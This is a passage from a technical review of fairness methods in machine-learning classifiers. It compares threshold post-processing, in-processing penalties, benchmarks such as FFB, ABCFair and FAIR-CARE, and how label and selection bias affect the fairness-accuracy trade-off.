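Thresholds can also fail to produce parity if the user sets them badly. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested a standard tool, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, on eight prediction problems, including income in a sample of 100,000 people from the American Community Survey. Of 14 model-dataset combinations with an initial parity gap above 20 points, the tool narrowed the gap in nine and failed in five. Of four with an initial gap below 5 points, it widened the gap in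 three.

Narla had fitted the thresholds on the same data that trained the models. All five failures at the high end reversed after one of two changes: fitting the thresholds on held-out data or ignoring very small groups. These failures are therefore better evidence of a measurement problem than of a flaw in the thresholds themselves. Cruz and Hardt avoided the problem by using separate validation data, with more than 100,000 records in each census task. An organisation with a few hundred records per group can't expect its thresholds to be nearly as precise.

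Narla also found that the tool's results varied between identical runs, because it makes some decisions at random and did not fix its random seed by default. An applicant near the threshold could be accepted in one run and rejected in the next.

### Retraining the last layer

In *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, Chai, Lu and Wang (2026) object to frontiers drawn by post-processing one trained network, because other methods sometimes achieve better trade-offs. They ask what the best trade-off is that a given type of network could achieve.

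To estimate this, they treat the true-positive and true-negative rates of the two groups as four free variables and look for the most accurate combination with a permitted level of unfairness. Overall accuracy can't exceed that of ordinary training, and accuracy within a group can't exceed that of the better of two ordinary models, one trained on everyone and one on that group alone.

The result is an upper limit and can be loose, because the four rates may not be achievable with any real set of scores. Under these limits, full parity reduces accuracy only if the two groups' error rates total less than the difference in their base rates. In the earlier example with evenly spread probabilities, the limit would allow parity at 71.25% accuracy, but the best possible classifier reaches only 70%. The same calculation gives no loss on Adult, where Chai and colleagues' network was 85.2% accurate.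 They nevertheless report that their parity frontier falls noticeably, so their calculation may include restrictions that the published formula omits.

Their frontier for equalized odds is almost flat, which they take as a sign that the criterion need not reduce accuracy. This is weak evidence, because their frontier is only an upper limit and the true frontier could be well below it.

Their second contribution is a method that retrains only the network's last layer, using the protected attribute to give each group its own constant term, or bias. If the layer's other weights stay the same, changing these constants is the same as changing group-specific thresholds. The method can also change the weights, which makes it more flexible than thresholding.

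G-STAR, which sets group-specific thresholds, was tested on COMPAS, Adult and CelebA, which contains about 200,000 face photographs labelled as attractive or not. The table gives accuracy and the parity gap in points, averaged over three runs. FOC is another post-processing method based on scores.

| Method | COMPAS | Adult | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 65.58%, gap 22.89 | 85.16%, gap 17.67 | 82.67%, gap 18.62 |
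| G-STAR | 64.08%, gap 2.31 | 82.20%, gap 3.16 | 81.13%, gap 5.16 |
| FOC | 63.96%, gap 1.06 | 83.25%, gap 3.17 | 81.27%, gap 3.14 |
| Retrained last layer | 64.24%, gap 1.31 | 83.64%, gap 3.03 | 81.17%, gap 2.93 |

Retraining dominates G-STAR on all three datasets but dominates FOC only on Adult, where its lead of 0.39 points is smaller than the variation between runs. For equalized odds, which Chai and colleagues did not test with FOC, retraining dominates G-STAR on COMPAS and CelebA. On Adult, it is 1.3 points more accurate but has a slightly larger violation.

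These results don't contradict Cruz and Hardt. On Adult, FOC was a full point more accurate than G-STAR at almost the same parity gap, which suggests that G-STAR had not found the best thresholds. Some of retraining's lead over G-STAR may come from those poor thresholds. Chai and colleagues also did not unprocess the retrained networks. Cruz and Hardt would have applied thresholds to the retrained networks' scores if retraining had improved them. The networks in these tests, trained on photographs or fairly small tables, may well have scores too far from the true probabilities for the theory to apply.

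### Training a network to be thresholded

A user may also want to change the permitted gap after training, for instance if a regulator tightens the rules. This is easy with thresholds, but most in-processing methods require a new model. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, keep the thresholds but train the network so that applying them later loses less accuracy. Their criterion is the parity gap, so their results bear directly on neutrality.

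They start from a formula for the accuracy a classifier regains when the user relaxes full parity. In the example with evenly spread probabilities, full parity puts group A's threshold at 0.6. A small relaxation lets the lender accept people just below 0.6 again, and each of them adds almost 0.2 expected correct decisions. Accepting someone at 0.51 would add only 0.02. So accuracy returns faster when more people are just below the fairest threshold. Their method, Guidance to Fairest-Boundary (GFB), penalises scores between 0.5 and the fairest threshold for being far from that threshold, while a second penalty keeps the predictions accurate.

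The formula describes the slope of the trade-off curve, not its height. Moving someone's score from 0.51 to 0.59 increases the gain from relaxing the constraint, but it also makes rejecting that person under full parity a worse mistake. The new features cannot contain more information about the label than the original ones, so GFB can raise the frontier only if the original scores were imperfect.

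The experiments compared GFB with FairBayes, which applies Zeng and colleagues' optimal thresholds to an ordinary network, and with three in-processing methods. Two of these, EPO and FairBiNN, need a new network for each setting, while the third, YOTO, is Taufiq and colleagues' single adjustable network. The table gives each method's hypervolume, averaged over five runs. Hypervolume is the area of the rescaled plot that a method's results dominate, so larger is better. UTKFace contains more than 20,000 face photographs, and the task is to predict whether a person is at least 30.

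| Dataset | FairBayes | GFB | EPO | FairBiNN | YOTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.726 | 0.820 | 0.773 | 0.692 | 0.607 |
| UTKFace | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.846 | 0.888 | 0.748 |
| Adult | 0.785 | 0.801 | 0.724 | 0.755 | 0.649 |
| COMPAS | 0.760 | 0.816 | 0.819 | 0.841 | 0.644 |

GFB had a higher average than FairBayes on every dataset, but only the CelebA result is decisive. On COMPAS the median lead was just 0.002, so a minority of runs produced most of the average difference. On Adult, GFB's curve was not clearly better than FairBayes's. Training GFB on CelebA took about 50 minutes, compared with 30 for FairBayes and 76 for each setting of EPO. After training, GFB could find new thresholds in about 0.05 seconds.

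The figures for plain thresholds challenge Cruz and Hardt more directly. FairBayes did worse than both EPO and FairBiNN on UTKFace and COMPAS, and worse than EPO on CelebA. UTKFace and CelebA consist of images, which Cruz and Hardt did not study, and they deliberately avoided COMPAS because of measurement errors and features that leak the label. On Adult, the dataset most like their census surveys, plain thresholds beat all three in-processing methods.

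The comparison also favours EPO and FairBiNN. Each of their curves draws on ten separately trained networks, and the best of these determine the hypervolume, whereas FairBayes uses one network. Unprocessing would remove this advantage by resetting the thresholds of those ten networks, picking the most accurate and applying parity thresholds to it, but Sakata and Fukuchi did not do this. If the resulting curve still fell short of FairBiNN's on UTKFace, that would be a real counterexample to neutrality.

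## Benchmarks of methods that act during training

In-processing methods still matter where the law forbids group-specific thresholds, and some beat plain thresholds on photographs. Since 2017, most have added a penalty to the training objective, trained the classifier against an adversary, or solved a series of reweighted problems. Four benchmarks published between 2024 and 2026 compare such methods and rank them differently.

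### Penalties and adversaries

The simplest penalty uses the difference between the groups' average scores:

loss + λ × | A's average score − B's average score |

Han, Chi and colleagues (2024) call this method DiffDP in *FFB* (Fair Fairness Benchmark). For the ten loan applicants, the penalty is 0.27λ, although the acceptance rates differ by 0.40. Like other penalties on average scores, the DiffDP penalty can be small even when the gap in decisions is large.

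The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is harder to satisfy in this way. It compares people in pairs, and the penalty grows when members of the same group have more similar scores than members of different groups. With a suitable measure of similarity, the penalty is zero only if the two groups have identical score distributions.

Adversarial debiasing replaces the fixed formula with a second network, which tries to guess each person's group from the classifier's score. The classifier minimises

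label loss − λ × adversary's loss

while the adversary minimises its own loss. Han and colleagues train the two together by gradient reversal, which passes the adversary's corrections back to the classifier with the sign flipped. The penalty is only as good as the current adversary. If the adversary has not yet learned to spot a pattern, the classifier pays nothing for it, and every improvement in one network changes the problem for the other. In a variant called LAFTR, the adversary reads the classifier's internal features instead of its scores.

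### One round of ExpGrad

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues introduced ExpGrad (exponentiated gradient) in 2018. It limits the gap in decisions, so it doesn't need a smooth substitute. It works with any learning algorithm that accepts weighted records.

ExpGrad puts one price on a gap in favour of group A and another on a gap in favour of group B. Let λ be the difference between these prices, a and b the groups' shares of the population, and y the label, 1 for people who repay and 0 for the rest. Up to a constant factor, accepting a person instead of rejecting them costs

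- (1 − 2y) + λ/a for a member of A
- (1 − 2y) − λ/b for a member of B

This is the same calculation that gave the optimal thresholds, but it uses the recorded label instead of the true probability. The person's training label becomes "accept" if the cost is negative and "reject" if it is positive. The size of the cost becomes the record's weight.

The prices start out equal, so λ is zero and the first classifier is an ordinary one. For the ten applicants, it accepts 80% of A and 40% of B. ExpGrad then multiplies the price on A's lead by e raised to the power 0.4 × the step size, divides the other price by the same factor, and rescales both to keep their total under a cap. With a step size of 0.5, a cap of 1 and no permitted gap, λ becomes 0.13. The next training set looks like this:

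| Applicants | Training label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers in A | accept | 0.74 |
| Non-repayers in A | reject | 1.26 |
| Repayers in B | accept | 1.26 |
| Non-repayers in B | reject | 0.74 |

If the scores are true probabilities and the learning algorithm can see the group, these weights have the same effect as cut-offs of 0.63 for A and 0.37 for B. The new classifier accepts three people from each group, so the prices stay where they are and the next round gives the same classifier again. (Had λ passed 0.5, the repayers in A would have received the label "reject", much as in massaging.)

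ExpGrad returns all the classifiers it has trained and picks one at random for each decision. After ten rounds in this example, an applicant would have a one-in-ten chance of getting the original classifier, and the expected gap would be 4 points. Further rounds shrink the gap. The two classifiers treat applicants 4 and 8 differently, so their outcomes depend on which one is picked.

### Can a user control the trade-off?

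Han and colleagues built their benchmark partly because published results were hard to compare. Five earlier papers reported accuracies on the Adult dataset ranging from about 68% to 85%, and two of these were below the 75% achieved by predicting a low income for everyone. Han and colleagues attribute the spread to differences in how the data were prepared and split into training and test sets.

One benchmark compared seven fairness methods with ordinary training. It used the same procedure to train 45,079 models on 14 datasets of tables and photographs and one of online comments. For most methods, increasing the neutralization parameter reduced the parity gap, so a user could adjust the trade-off between accuracy and parity. HSIC had the best trade-off overall, though it did less well on photographs.

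Adversarial debiasing was the exception, as its points were scattered over the plot and changing its parameter had no dependable effect. LAFTR also uses an adversary, yet its fairness measures were the steadiest of all the methods during training, so the adversary can't be the whole explanation. On the online comments, no method's parameter affected the parity gap, but the parameters changed the ratio of the two acceptance rates. That could happen if the penalties mainly changed how many comments the classifier flagged.

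For every method, the fairness measures varied more than accuracy did during training on tabular and image data. Stopping training slightly earlier or later can therefore change a method's measured fairness more than its accuracy. Han and colleagues also tested image networks with between 12 million and 127 million parameters and found no clear relationship between size and either accuracy or fairness.

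Even a controllable penalty can be awkward to tune. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, predicted incomes in Oklahoma and tried to keep the average loss of white and non-white people within 0.005 of each other. One of their baselines was a penalty on the difference in accuracy between the groups:

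| Penalty weight | Loss | Violation of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.406 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.406 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.421 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.539 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.676 | 0.001 |

An untrained network has a loss of about 0.7, so the network trained with a weight of 4 had learned almost nothing. Most of the deterioration occurred between weights of 2 and 4, and nobody could have predicted that range.

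Kliachkin and colleagues recommend stating the limit directly:

minimise the loss, subject to each group's loss being within δ of the average across groups

Several algorithms have been tested for training neural networks under fairness constraints. Like ExpGrad, an augmented Lagrangian method increases the penalty on a constraint while the network violates it, but it keeps updating a single network. The switching subgradient method takes a step to reduce the violation whenever the violation is too large, and otherwise takes a step to reduce the loss. No existing algorithm has a guarantee for neural networks, whose losses are neither convex nor smooth.

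The augmented Lagrangian methods were much less sensitive to their settings. Across the twelve combinations tried on the Oklahoma data, the loss stayed between 0.42 and 0.46. A well-tuned penalty could still match them. In a second test, on incomes in Virginia with five categories of marital status, a penalty weight of 0.4 gave a loss of 0.512 and almost no violation, while the smoothed augmented Lagrangian method gave losses of 0.530 to 0.542. Here, using a constraint helped mainly by removing the need to search for a good penalty weight.

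### Datasets with no gap to close

A benchmark is a weak test of a fairness method if ordinary training is already neutral. Han and colleagues checked for this by training ordinary networks ten times on each dataset. The parity gaps of these networks are the main ones the benchmark prints as numbers, because it shows the fairness methods' gaps only as points on plots. The table gives a selection, with standard deviations.

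| Task | Protected attribute | Accuracy | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA photographs, attractive or not | Sex | 78.2% | 52.4 ± 1.3 |
| UTKFace photographs, age | Sex | 83.3% | 25.7 ± 1.9 |
| COMPAS | Race | 67.1% | 16.8 ± 3.5 |
| Adult | Sex | 85.4% | 16.7 ± 0.7 |
| Census survey, income | Sex | 82.3% | 9.1 ± 0.3 |
| German credit | Sex | 75.4% | 7.4 ± 4.4 |
| Census survey, employment | Sex | 81.6% | 0.6 ± 0.2 |
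| Census survey, change of address | Sex | 76.8% | 0.2 ± 0.2 |

Han and colleagues advise against using the last two datasets for fairness research, but their main plot for tabular data includes both. The plot divides each method's gap by the ordinary network's gap, so a method that raised the change-of-address gap from 0.2 to 0.4 points would appear to have doubled the discrimination. Dividing by numbers this close to zero may explain some of the scatter in the plot, and perhaps some of the adversarial method's bad reputation.

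Whether a dataset is suitable also depends on the criterion. The employment task is useless for testing parity, because the gap between men and women is 0.6 points, but it is quite good for testing equalized odds, where the violation is 10.8.

*FAIR-CARE* (Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi, 2026) reports a similar case among seven healthcare datasets. On US hospital records of diabetes patients, ordinary models already satisfied 9 to 11 of the 11 fairness measures. But the best of them was only 61.6% accurate, and a model that can barely tell patients apart has little opportunity to treat groups differently.

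### Why the published rankings disagree

In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) tested ten methods while varying the fairness criterion, the definition of the groups and the form of the output. They argue that no single method is best, because methods solve different versions of the problem.

The violation of parity here is the largest relative difference between a group's acceptance rate and the overall rate. For the ten applicants, it is 80%/60% − 1, or 0.33. A lender that accepted 8% of A and 4% of B would have the same violation, even though its parity gap is only 4 points.

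The definition of the groups can matter more than the choice of method. Defrance and colleagues tested an ordinary network on predicting who has public health insurance, with sex, age and race as protected attributes. The violation in average scores was 0.046 with two groups, one advantaged and one disadvantaged. It rose to 0.17 when they took each attribute separately and reported the worst result, and to 0.48 when they treated every combination of attributes as a group. Han and colleagues had rejected a smaller version of this task as too neutral after checking sex and race one at a time.

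The ranking of the methods reversed when the form of the output changed. The next table shows the results for each attribute separately. Error Parity is Cruz and Hardt's group-specific thresholding method. The fairret projection penalises the distance between a network's scores and the nearest set of scores that meets the criterion.

| Method | Scores: AUC under a limit on average scores | Decisions: accuracy with a violation of at most 0.30 |
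|---|---|---|
| Fairret projection | 81.2% | limit not met |
| Prejudice remover | 79.2% | limit not met |
| Error Parity | 68.0% | 78.3% |
| ExpGrad | 65–71% | 72.3% |

Error Parity would rank near the bottom for someone who needs scores but first for someone who needs decisions. Its low AUC is probably a result of treating yes-or-no outputs as scores. For example, the adjusted scores of the neutral lender with cut-offs of 0.65 and 0.40 have an AUC of 0.84, but its decisions alone have an AUC of 0.70 because they don't rank the people within each outcome. The two penalties, by contrast, act on scores instead of decisions.

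Methods also differ in whether they use the protected attribute to make a decision. Error Parity requires each person's group as an input, so some of its lead on decisions may come from that extra information. ABCFair lets the user add the attribute to every model's inputs, but Defrance and colleagues do not report how much this changes the results. The effect could be large, as it was in the earlier example with evenly spread probabilities.

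Kliachkin and colleagues' results are a good example of a mismatch between what a method controls and what a benchmark measures. Their constraints limit differences in loss, but they also report how far the acceptance rates are from neutrality, using the average distance between each group's rate and the mean of the groups' rates. On the Oklahoma test data:

| Training method | Error rate | Distance from neutrality (points) |
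|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.9% | 9.8 |
| Penalty | 21.1% | 9.1 |
| Switching subgradient | 21.2% | 10.3 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 22.3% | 8.3 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 23.9% | 8.6 |
| Plain augmented Lagrangian | 24.4% | 5.8 |

The plain augmented Lagrangian method came closest to neutrality, with a distance of 5.8 points, but a much cruder procedure would do about as well. Applying the ordinary network to a random 59% of people and rejecting the rest would give the same distance, with an error rate of about 24% if three quarters of the sample are white. The algorithm was set up to equalise losses rather than acceptance rates, so this comparison doesn't count against it for that purpose.

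In the same comparison, the switching subgradient method cut the distance between the two groups' score distributions from 0.183 to 0.018, but its decisions became slightly less neutral. Kliachkin and colleagues observe that its scores bunched together in the middle of the range because it had failed to reduce the loss, and compressing the scores is enough to shrink this distance.

A tolerance can also hide differences between groups. Criscuolo and colleagues count a fairness measure as satisfied if it is within 0.15 of zero, and they rank methods by the number of measures satisfied. In their stroke data, 5% of patients have the positive label and about half live in rural areas. A classifier that flagged 5% of patients, all of them urban, would have a parity gap of about 0.10 and would pass. It would fail their alternative test, which uses the ratio of the two groups' rates instead of the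 difference.

Unequal tuning can also determine how methods rank. Criscuolo and colleagues mostly used default settings, but the learned fair representations method did so badly at first that the team repeatedly adjusted its main parameter and gave it a balanced subset of about 1,000 records. It was then the most accurate pre-processing method. In ABCFair, the same method had an AUC of 63.0%, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training.

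### What the four benchmarks have in common

In all four benchmarks, making a model fairer usually lowered its accuracy on the recorded labels, although Defrance and colleagues saw a different pattern when they tested against less biased labels. The size of the loss varied widely. The fairret projection lost no AUC at any limit in the insurance task, while the methods that Criscuolo and colleagues rate best for fairness lowered accuracy by about 10 points on average.

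Doing well on one criterion also did not reliably mean doing well on others. Kliachkin and colleagues' plain augmented Lagrangian method made the most neutral decisions but had by far the worst result on sufficiency, which requires that people with the same prediction be equally likely to have a positive label, whatever their group. In ABCFair, the prejudice remover and LAFTR achieved good trade-offs on equal true-positive rates, although they target other criteria.

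The benchmarks give conflicting results on which family is best. Adversarial debiasing was erratic in Han and colleagues' tests, but Criscuolo and colleagues found few significant differences between it, the prejudice remover and ExpGrad. Their tests had little statistical power to detect differences. For example, the sepsis data contains 878 patients, about 35 of whom died, so each of the five test sets has only around seven deaths. LAFTR was the steadiest method in Han and colleagues' benchmark but among the least steady in ABCFair, where its AUC in one set-up had a standard error of 2.9 points, compared with 0.1 or less for most of the others.

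ExpGrad's results differ the most between benchmarks. In FAIR-CARE, it ranked first of the three in-processing methods on precision, recall and related measures in most comparisons, but it led on accuracy only for datasets where both groups and labels were imbalanced. It was also one of the two strongest alternatives to thresholds in Cruz and Hardt's census experiments. In ABCFair, under the tightest limit on decisions with each attribute taken separately, its accuracy was 49.6% (standard error 7.5 points). Always predicting the more common label would have been about 63% accurate, based on the label shares in Han and colleagues' version of the data. Cruz and Hardt mostly paired ExpGrad with fast, reliable learners such as boosted trees, whereas ABCFair used a neural network. ExpGrad solves a new weighted problem in every round, and its theory assumes that the learner solves each one well,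 so a network that trains poorly on some of them could account for much of the difference.

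## Experiments in which the labels themselves are biased

Kamiran and Calders conceded that accuracy is a debatable measure when the recorded labels come from biased decisions. A classifier that copies the bias scores higher on such labels, so the measured loss of accuracy from enforcing neutrality may be partly or wholly an artefact of the test data.

Label bias means that the recorded labels are wrong in a way that depends on the group. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a US healthcare algorithm that used the cost of treatment as a stand-in for how ill people were. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on others with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker on average at the same risk score.

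Selection bias means the data contain the wrong mix of people, even if every label is right. The Dutch tax administration's fraud records relied heavily on tips from the public. If people reported foreign residents more readily than Dutch ones, fraud by Dutch residents would be missing from the records.

### One set of records, two possible truths

Suppose an employer has ratings of 200 past employees, 100 from each of two groups. Half of each group have a degree. The table shows how many employees their managers rated as good.

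| | With a degree (50 per group) | Without a degree (50 per group) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 10 |
| Group B | 20 | 5 |

The most accurate classifier on these records accepts only members of A with a degree. It agrees with 77.5% of the ratings and has a parity gap of 50 points. The most accurate neutral classifier accepts everyone with a degree and agrees with 72.5% of the ratings, so it appears 5 points less accurate on a trade-off plot.

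Now suppose the managers had marked down half of the good employees in group B, and both groups actually had 40 good employees with degrees and 10 without. The unconstrained classifier classifies only 65% of people correctly, because it rejects all 50 good employees in B. The neutral one classifies 80% correctly, so parity raises true accuracy by 15 percentage points.

But perhaps the ratings were correct and group B really had fewer good employees. Then the original figures are right, and parity lowers accuracy by 5 points. The records are identical in both cases, so the employer can't tell from them whether parity helps or harms.

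### Training on unfair labels and scoring on fair ones

Researchers can avoid this problem by simulating data for which they know the fair labels. In their 2017 paper, Kamishima and colleagues gave each of 10,000 simulated people 20 random yes-or-no features. Eighteen features determined the fair label, and the other two determined the protected attribute, each with a little noise. The unfair label depended on all 20, including the two that should have been irrelevant. The classifiers trained only on the unfair labels. The table gives averages over 100 pairs of training and test sets.

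| Method | Accuracy on unfair labels | Accuracy on fair labels | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic regression | 98.4% | 89.4% | 18.9 |
| Logistic regression with group offsets | 93.3% | 92.2% | 1.2 |
| Original prejudice remover | 92.8% | 92.0% | 3.3 |
| Modified prejudice remover | 92.4% | 90.6% | 2.0 |
| Two-naive-Bayes | 90.8% | 93.2% | 1.4 |

The usual trade-off between accuracy and neutrality appeared on the unfair labels, but on the fair labels all four fairness methods dominated plain logistic regression. Two-naive-Bayes was the least accurate of the ten classifiers when tested on unfair labels and the most accurate on fair ones.

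The test favours neutrality because the fair labels were designed to be independent of the group. Even so, group offsets raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 92.2%. A logistic regression trained on fair labels could presumably have reached about 98%, since the same kind of formula generated both sets of labels, so the offsets closed about a third of that gap. They shift everyone in a group equally, so the two irrelevant features still affect rankings within each group.

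### Varying the amount of bias

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, varied how much bias they added to two kinds of data: fully simulated data and COMPAS, where they treated recorded reoffending as the truth and corrupted it. They scored classifiers by F1, which penalizes both missed positives and false positives, and measured fairness by the ratio of the two groups' acceptance rates.

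The fairer classifiers sometimes scored lower when measured against the corrupted labels, but they did better than an ordinary classifier when measured against the original labels. Their lead grew as label bias increased. Wick and colleagues found this both in simulated data and in a version of COMPAS from which they had removed records until both groups had the same base rate.

They also tried COMPAS with its real difference in base rates. Parity lowered the score until they had added enough label bias, and then raised it. This is their most informative result because it shows that parity is worthwhile only when the label bias outweighs the real difference between the groups.

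Wick and colleagues acknowledge that their argument can seem circular, since they assume that the true labels are fair and then find that fairness improves accuracy. They respond that many neutral classifiers, such as a coin toss, are inaccurate, so a gain was possible but not guaranteed.

A second experiment fixed label bias at 20% and added selection bias by making positive cases from the protected group rarer in the training data. An ordinary classifier became unfair to the protected group. Reweighing and a penalty on the gap between groups in the training data both overcompensated and became unfair to the other group. Only one method kept the acceptance rates nearly equal, and it did so by learning from the biased labels but calculating its penalty on unlabelled people from the unbiased population.

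A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the paper, objected that it was unclear how anyone would collect such unlabelled data in practice. The reviewers agreed to accept the paper for its ideas but remained dissatisfied with the experiments.

### Why parity overshoots under selection bias

Favier and colleagues explain the difference between the two experiments. Label bias changes the labels but not the people in the data. A classifier's acceptance rates don't depend on the labels, so they are the same in the biased data as in the population. If the true labels are neutral, parity on the biased data is the right target. Selection bias changes who is in the data, so a classifier that is neutral in the population can have a gap in acceptance rates between groups in the training set.

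Suppose the employer rated everyone correctly and each group really had 40 good employees with degrees and 10 good employees without, but half of the good employees in group B left and took their files with them. Group B's remaining records would then include 20 good employees among the 30 with degrees and 5 among the 45 without.

The best rule is still to accept everyone with a degree, which classifies 80% of the original 200 people correctly and accepts half of each group. On the surviving records, though, it accepts 50% of A and only 40% of B. A method that enforces parity on those records has to close a gap that doesn't exist in the population. It loses the least accuracy on the records if it also accepts a random sixth of the people in B without degrees. On the original 200 people, this new rule accepts 58% of B and 50% of A, with an accuracy of 77.5%.

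Favier and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If selection bias has made positive cases rarer in one group's data but not in the other's, the correct classifier will have a gap between the groups on that data, except when the features carry no information about the label.

Reweighing avoids the trap in this example because it does not constrain the classifier's decisions. The best rule on the reweighted records is still to accept everyone with a degree. Favier and colleagues show that the weights exactly reverse one form of selection bias. But the experimental support is weak. Reweighing overcompensated in Wick and colleagues' test and fell short in Favier and colleagues' own simulations, perhaps because they combined it with a random forest. In those simulations, adversarial debiasing was the best method under label bias but did badly under selection bias.

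### When a fairness constraint recovers the best classifier

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that a fairness constraint can sometimes undo the bias completely. Their main theorem concerns equal true-positive rates (equal opportunity) and starts from a stylised population:

- Group B makes up a share r of the population. The best classifier accepts the same share of each group.
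- The true label differs from the best classifier's prediction with probability e, which is below one half and the same for everyone. Both groups therefore have the same base rate.
- Only group B's training data are biased. They retain a share k₊ of its positive cases and k₋ of its negative cases, chosen at random. A share m of the remaining positives then get a negative label, again at random.

The most accurate classifier on the biased data, among those with equal true-positive rates there, is also the best classifier for the real population if

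(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r × [ (1 − e)(1 − 2m)k₊ − e·k₋ ] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r × [ (1 − e)k₋ − e(1 − 2m)k₊ ] > 0

The best classifier always satisfies the constraint on the biased data, because the bias removes or relabels positive cases without regard to their features. The share of the remaining positives that a classifier accepts therefore stays the same. The two inequalities ensure that no other permitted classifier makes fewer errors on that data. If the upper inequality fails, rejecting everyone makes fewer errors than the best classifier, and if the lower one fails, accepting everyone does.

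The constraint works because a classifier that rejects everyone in B must also reject everyone in A, where the data are sound and the errors would be obvious. Group A must therefore be large enough and its labels predictable enough. If B is at most a third of the population and e is below a quarter, these conditions hold for any amount of this kind of bias short of losing or mislabelling every positive case.

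In the employer's first example, r is 0.5, e is 0.2, and no records are missing. The conditions then hold as long as managers mark down fewer than three quarters of the good employees in B. Above that level, the permitted classifier that does best on the records rejects everyone.

Other corrections work in fewer cases. Equalized odds fails under label bias because good employees in group B whom managers marked down count as false positives when a classifier correctly accepts them. Reweighting can correct missing positives or mislabelled positives, but not always both together. Suppose a quarter of each group is truly positive, and group B's data lose two thirds of the negatives while half of the positives are mislabelled as negative. A quarter of B's remaining records are then labelled positive, the same share as in A, so reweighting changes nothing and half of the truly positive people in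 B keep a negative label.

Blum and Stangl also conclude that parity fails under both kinds of bias. They give a clear counterexample for missing positives. If half of each group is positive and half of B's positives are missing, even a perfect classifier accepts 50% of A's records and 33% of B's. Their conclusion seems mistaken for label bias, because changing labels does not change acceptance rates.

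Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derive a separate condition for parity. With label bias alone, it simplifies to

2rm(1 − e) < 1 − 2e

The conditions for equal opportunity reduce to the same inequality, so under pure label bias the two constraints succeed or fail together.

Sharma and Deshpande also relax some of the original assumptions for equal opportunity. The same two inequalities are sufficient when e varies from person to person, as long as it stays below a fixed limit under one half. For arbitrary data, they compare the constrained classifier with one that may decline to decide uncertain cases. If the second classifier has equal true-positive rates on the cases it decides, the constrained classifier makes the same decisions on those cases. They also extend the result to any class of models whose best model is fair and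 remains the best after small changes to the data.

These extensions still require the right answer to satisfy the constraint in the real population. The bias must also be random within each combination of group and true label. Kamishima and colleagues' simulation did not meet the second requirement because its bias acted through two particular features, and the fairness methods recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

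### Guessed and actual school results

Real datasets with both biased and sounder labels are rare. Defrance and colleagues included one, covering 856 pupils, in their ABCFair benchmark. Lenders and Calders had shown people some facts about each pupil and asked them to guess whether the pupil would succeed. Defrance and colleagues trained models on these guesses, then tested the models against other guesses and against the pupils' actual results. The protected attributes were the pupils' sex and their parents' education.

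Fairer models were less accurate when scored against the guesses but more accurate when scored against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-offs on the guesses tended to do worse on the actual results, much as in Kamishima and colleagues' simulation. Ranking methods on biased labels can therefore put the one that best preserves the bias first.

This is better evidence than a simulation because nobody designed the bias to suit a theorem. However, it comes from one small dataset, with results averaged over five random splits, and the actual outcomes may also be somewhat biased. The guesses came from a study, so they may differ from the decisions of experienced teachers or admissions officers.

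### What the records can reveal

Outside such experiments, the case for parity depends on whether the groups' true base rates are equal. Sometimes outside evidence suggests that they are. Blum and Stangl point to offences that groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. In other cases, a real difference in income or health may result from injustice, but a classifier that ignores the difference will still make more errors.

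Favier and colleagues show that data alone can rule out some explanations but can't single out the right one. Selection bias in an otherwise neutral world could always account for a gap between two groups' labels. Label bias could do so only under certain conditions. One of their invented datasets shows how the conditions work:

| Degree | Men with a positive label | Women with a positive label |
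|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |

If these shares are exact probabilities and any mislabelling was random within each sex, the men's labels must be correct, because every man with a doctorate has a positive label and no man with a bachelor's degree does. The men's true base rate is therefore 71%. Two thirds of the women with doctorates have a positive label, so under the same assumptions at most a third of the truly positive women can have the wrong label. This puts the women's true base rate at 41% or less, so label bias can't explain the whole gap.

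Biased labels may explain part of the gap in positive labels between men and women. At every level of education, women's chance of a positive label is exactly two thirds of men's. This pattern would arise if men and women with the same education were equally likely to be qualified, but a third of the qualified women were wrongly labeled negative. Even with labels biased in this way, parity would be the wrong correction, because fewer of the women have advanced degrees. It would require accepting women with bachelor's degrees, none of whom are qualified, or rejecting qualified men.

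Favier and colleagues suggest that deleting the protected attribute, usually an inadequate remedy, could be reasonable in a case like this. In this example, a classifier that uses only degrees accepts everyone with a master's or a doctorate, which is also the most accurate rule for the true labels.

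## Trade-offs in public services and lending

An organisation that uses a classifier faces new applicants every year, a limited budget and laws about what the model may use. In a benchmark dataset, by contrast, the records never change and nobody acts on the predictions. Three cases documented in detail show how fairness and accuracy trade off in practice.

### Programmes with a fixed number of places

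Many public programmes can help only a fixed number of people and use a classifier to choose them. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested whether making these choices fairer makes them less accurate.

| Programme | Predicted outcome | Share with that outcome | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
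| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 12% | 500 | Race |
| Housing inspections, San José | Violation within a year | 43% | 500 | Neighbourhood income |
| School support, El Salvador | Pupil does not return next year | 25% | 10,000 | Pupils old for their grade, and others |
| Help for school fundraising, DonorsChoose | Project not fully funded in four months | 24% | 1,000 | School poverty |

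The first three came from work with government agencies. The fourth is an imagined service, built on public data from a US crowdfunding site.

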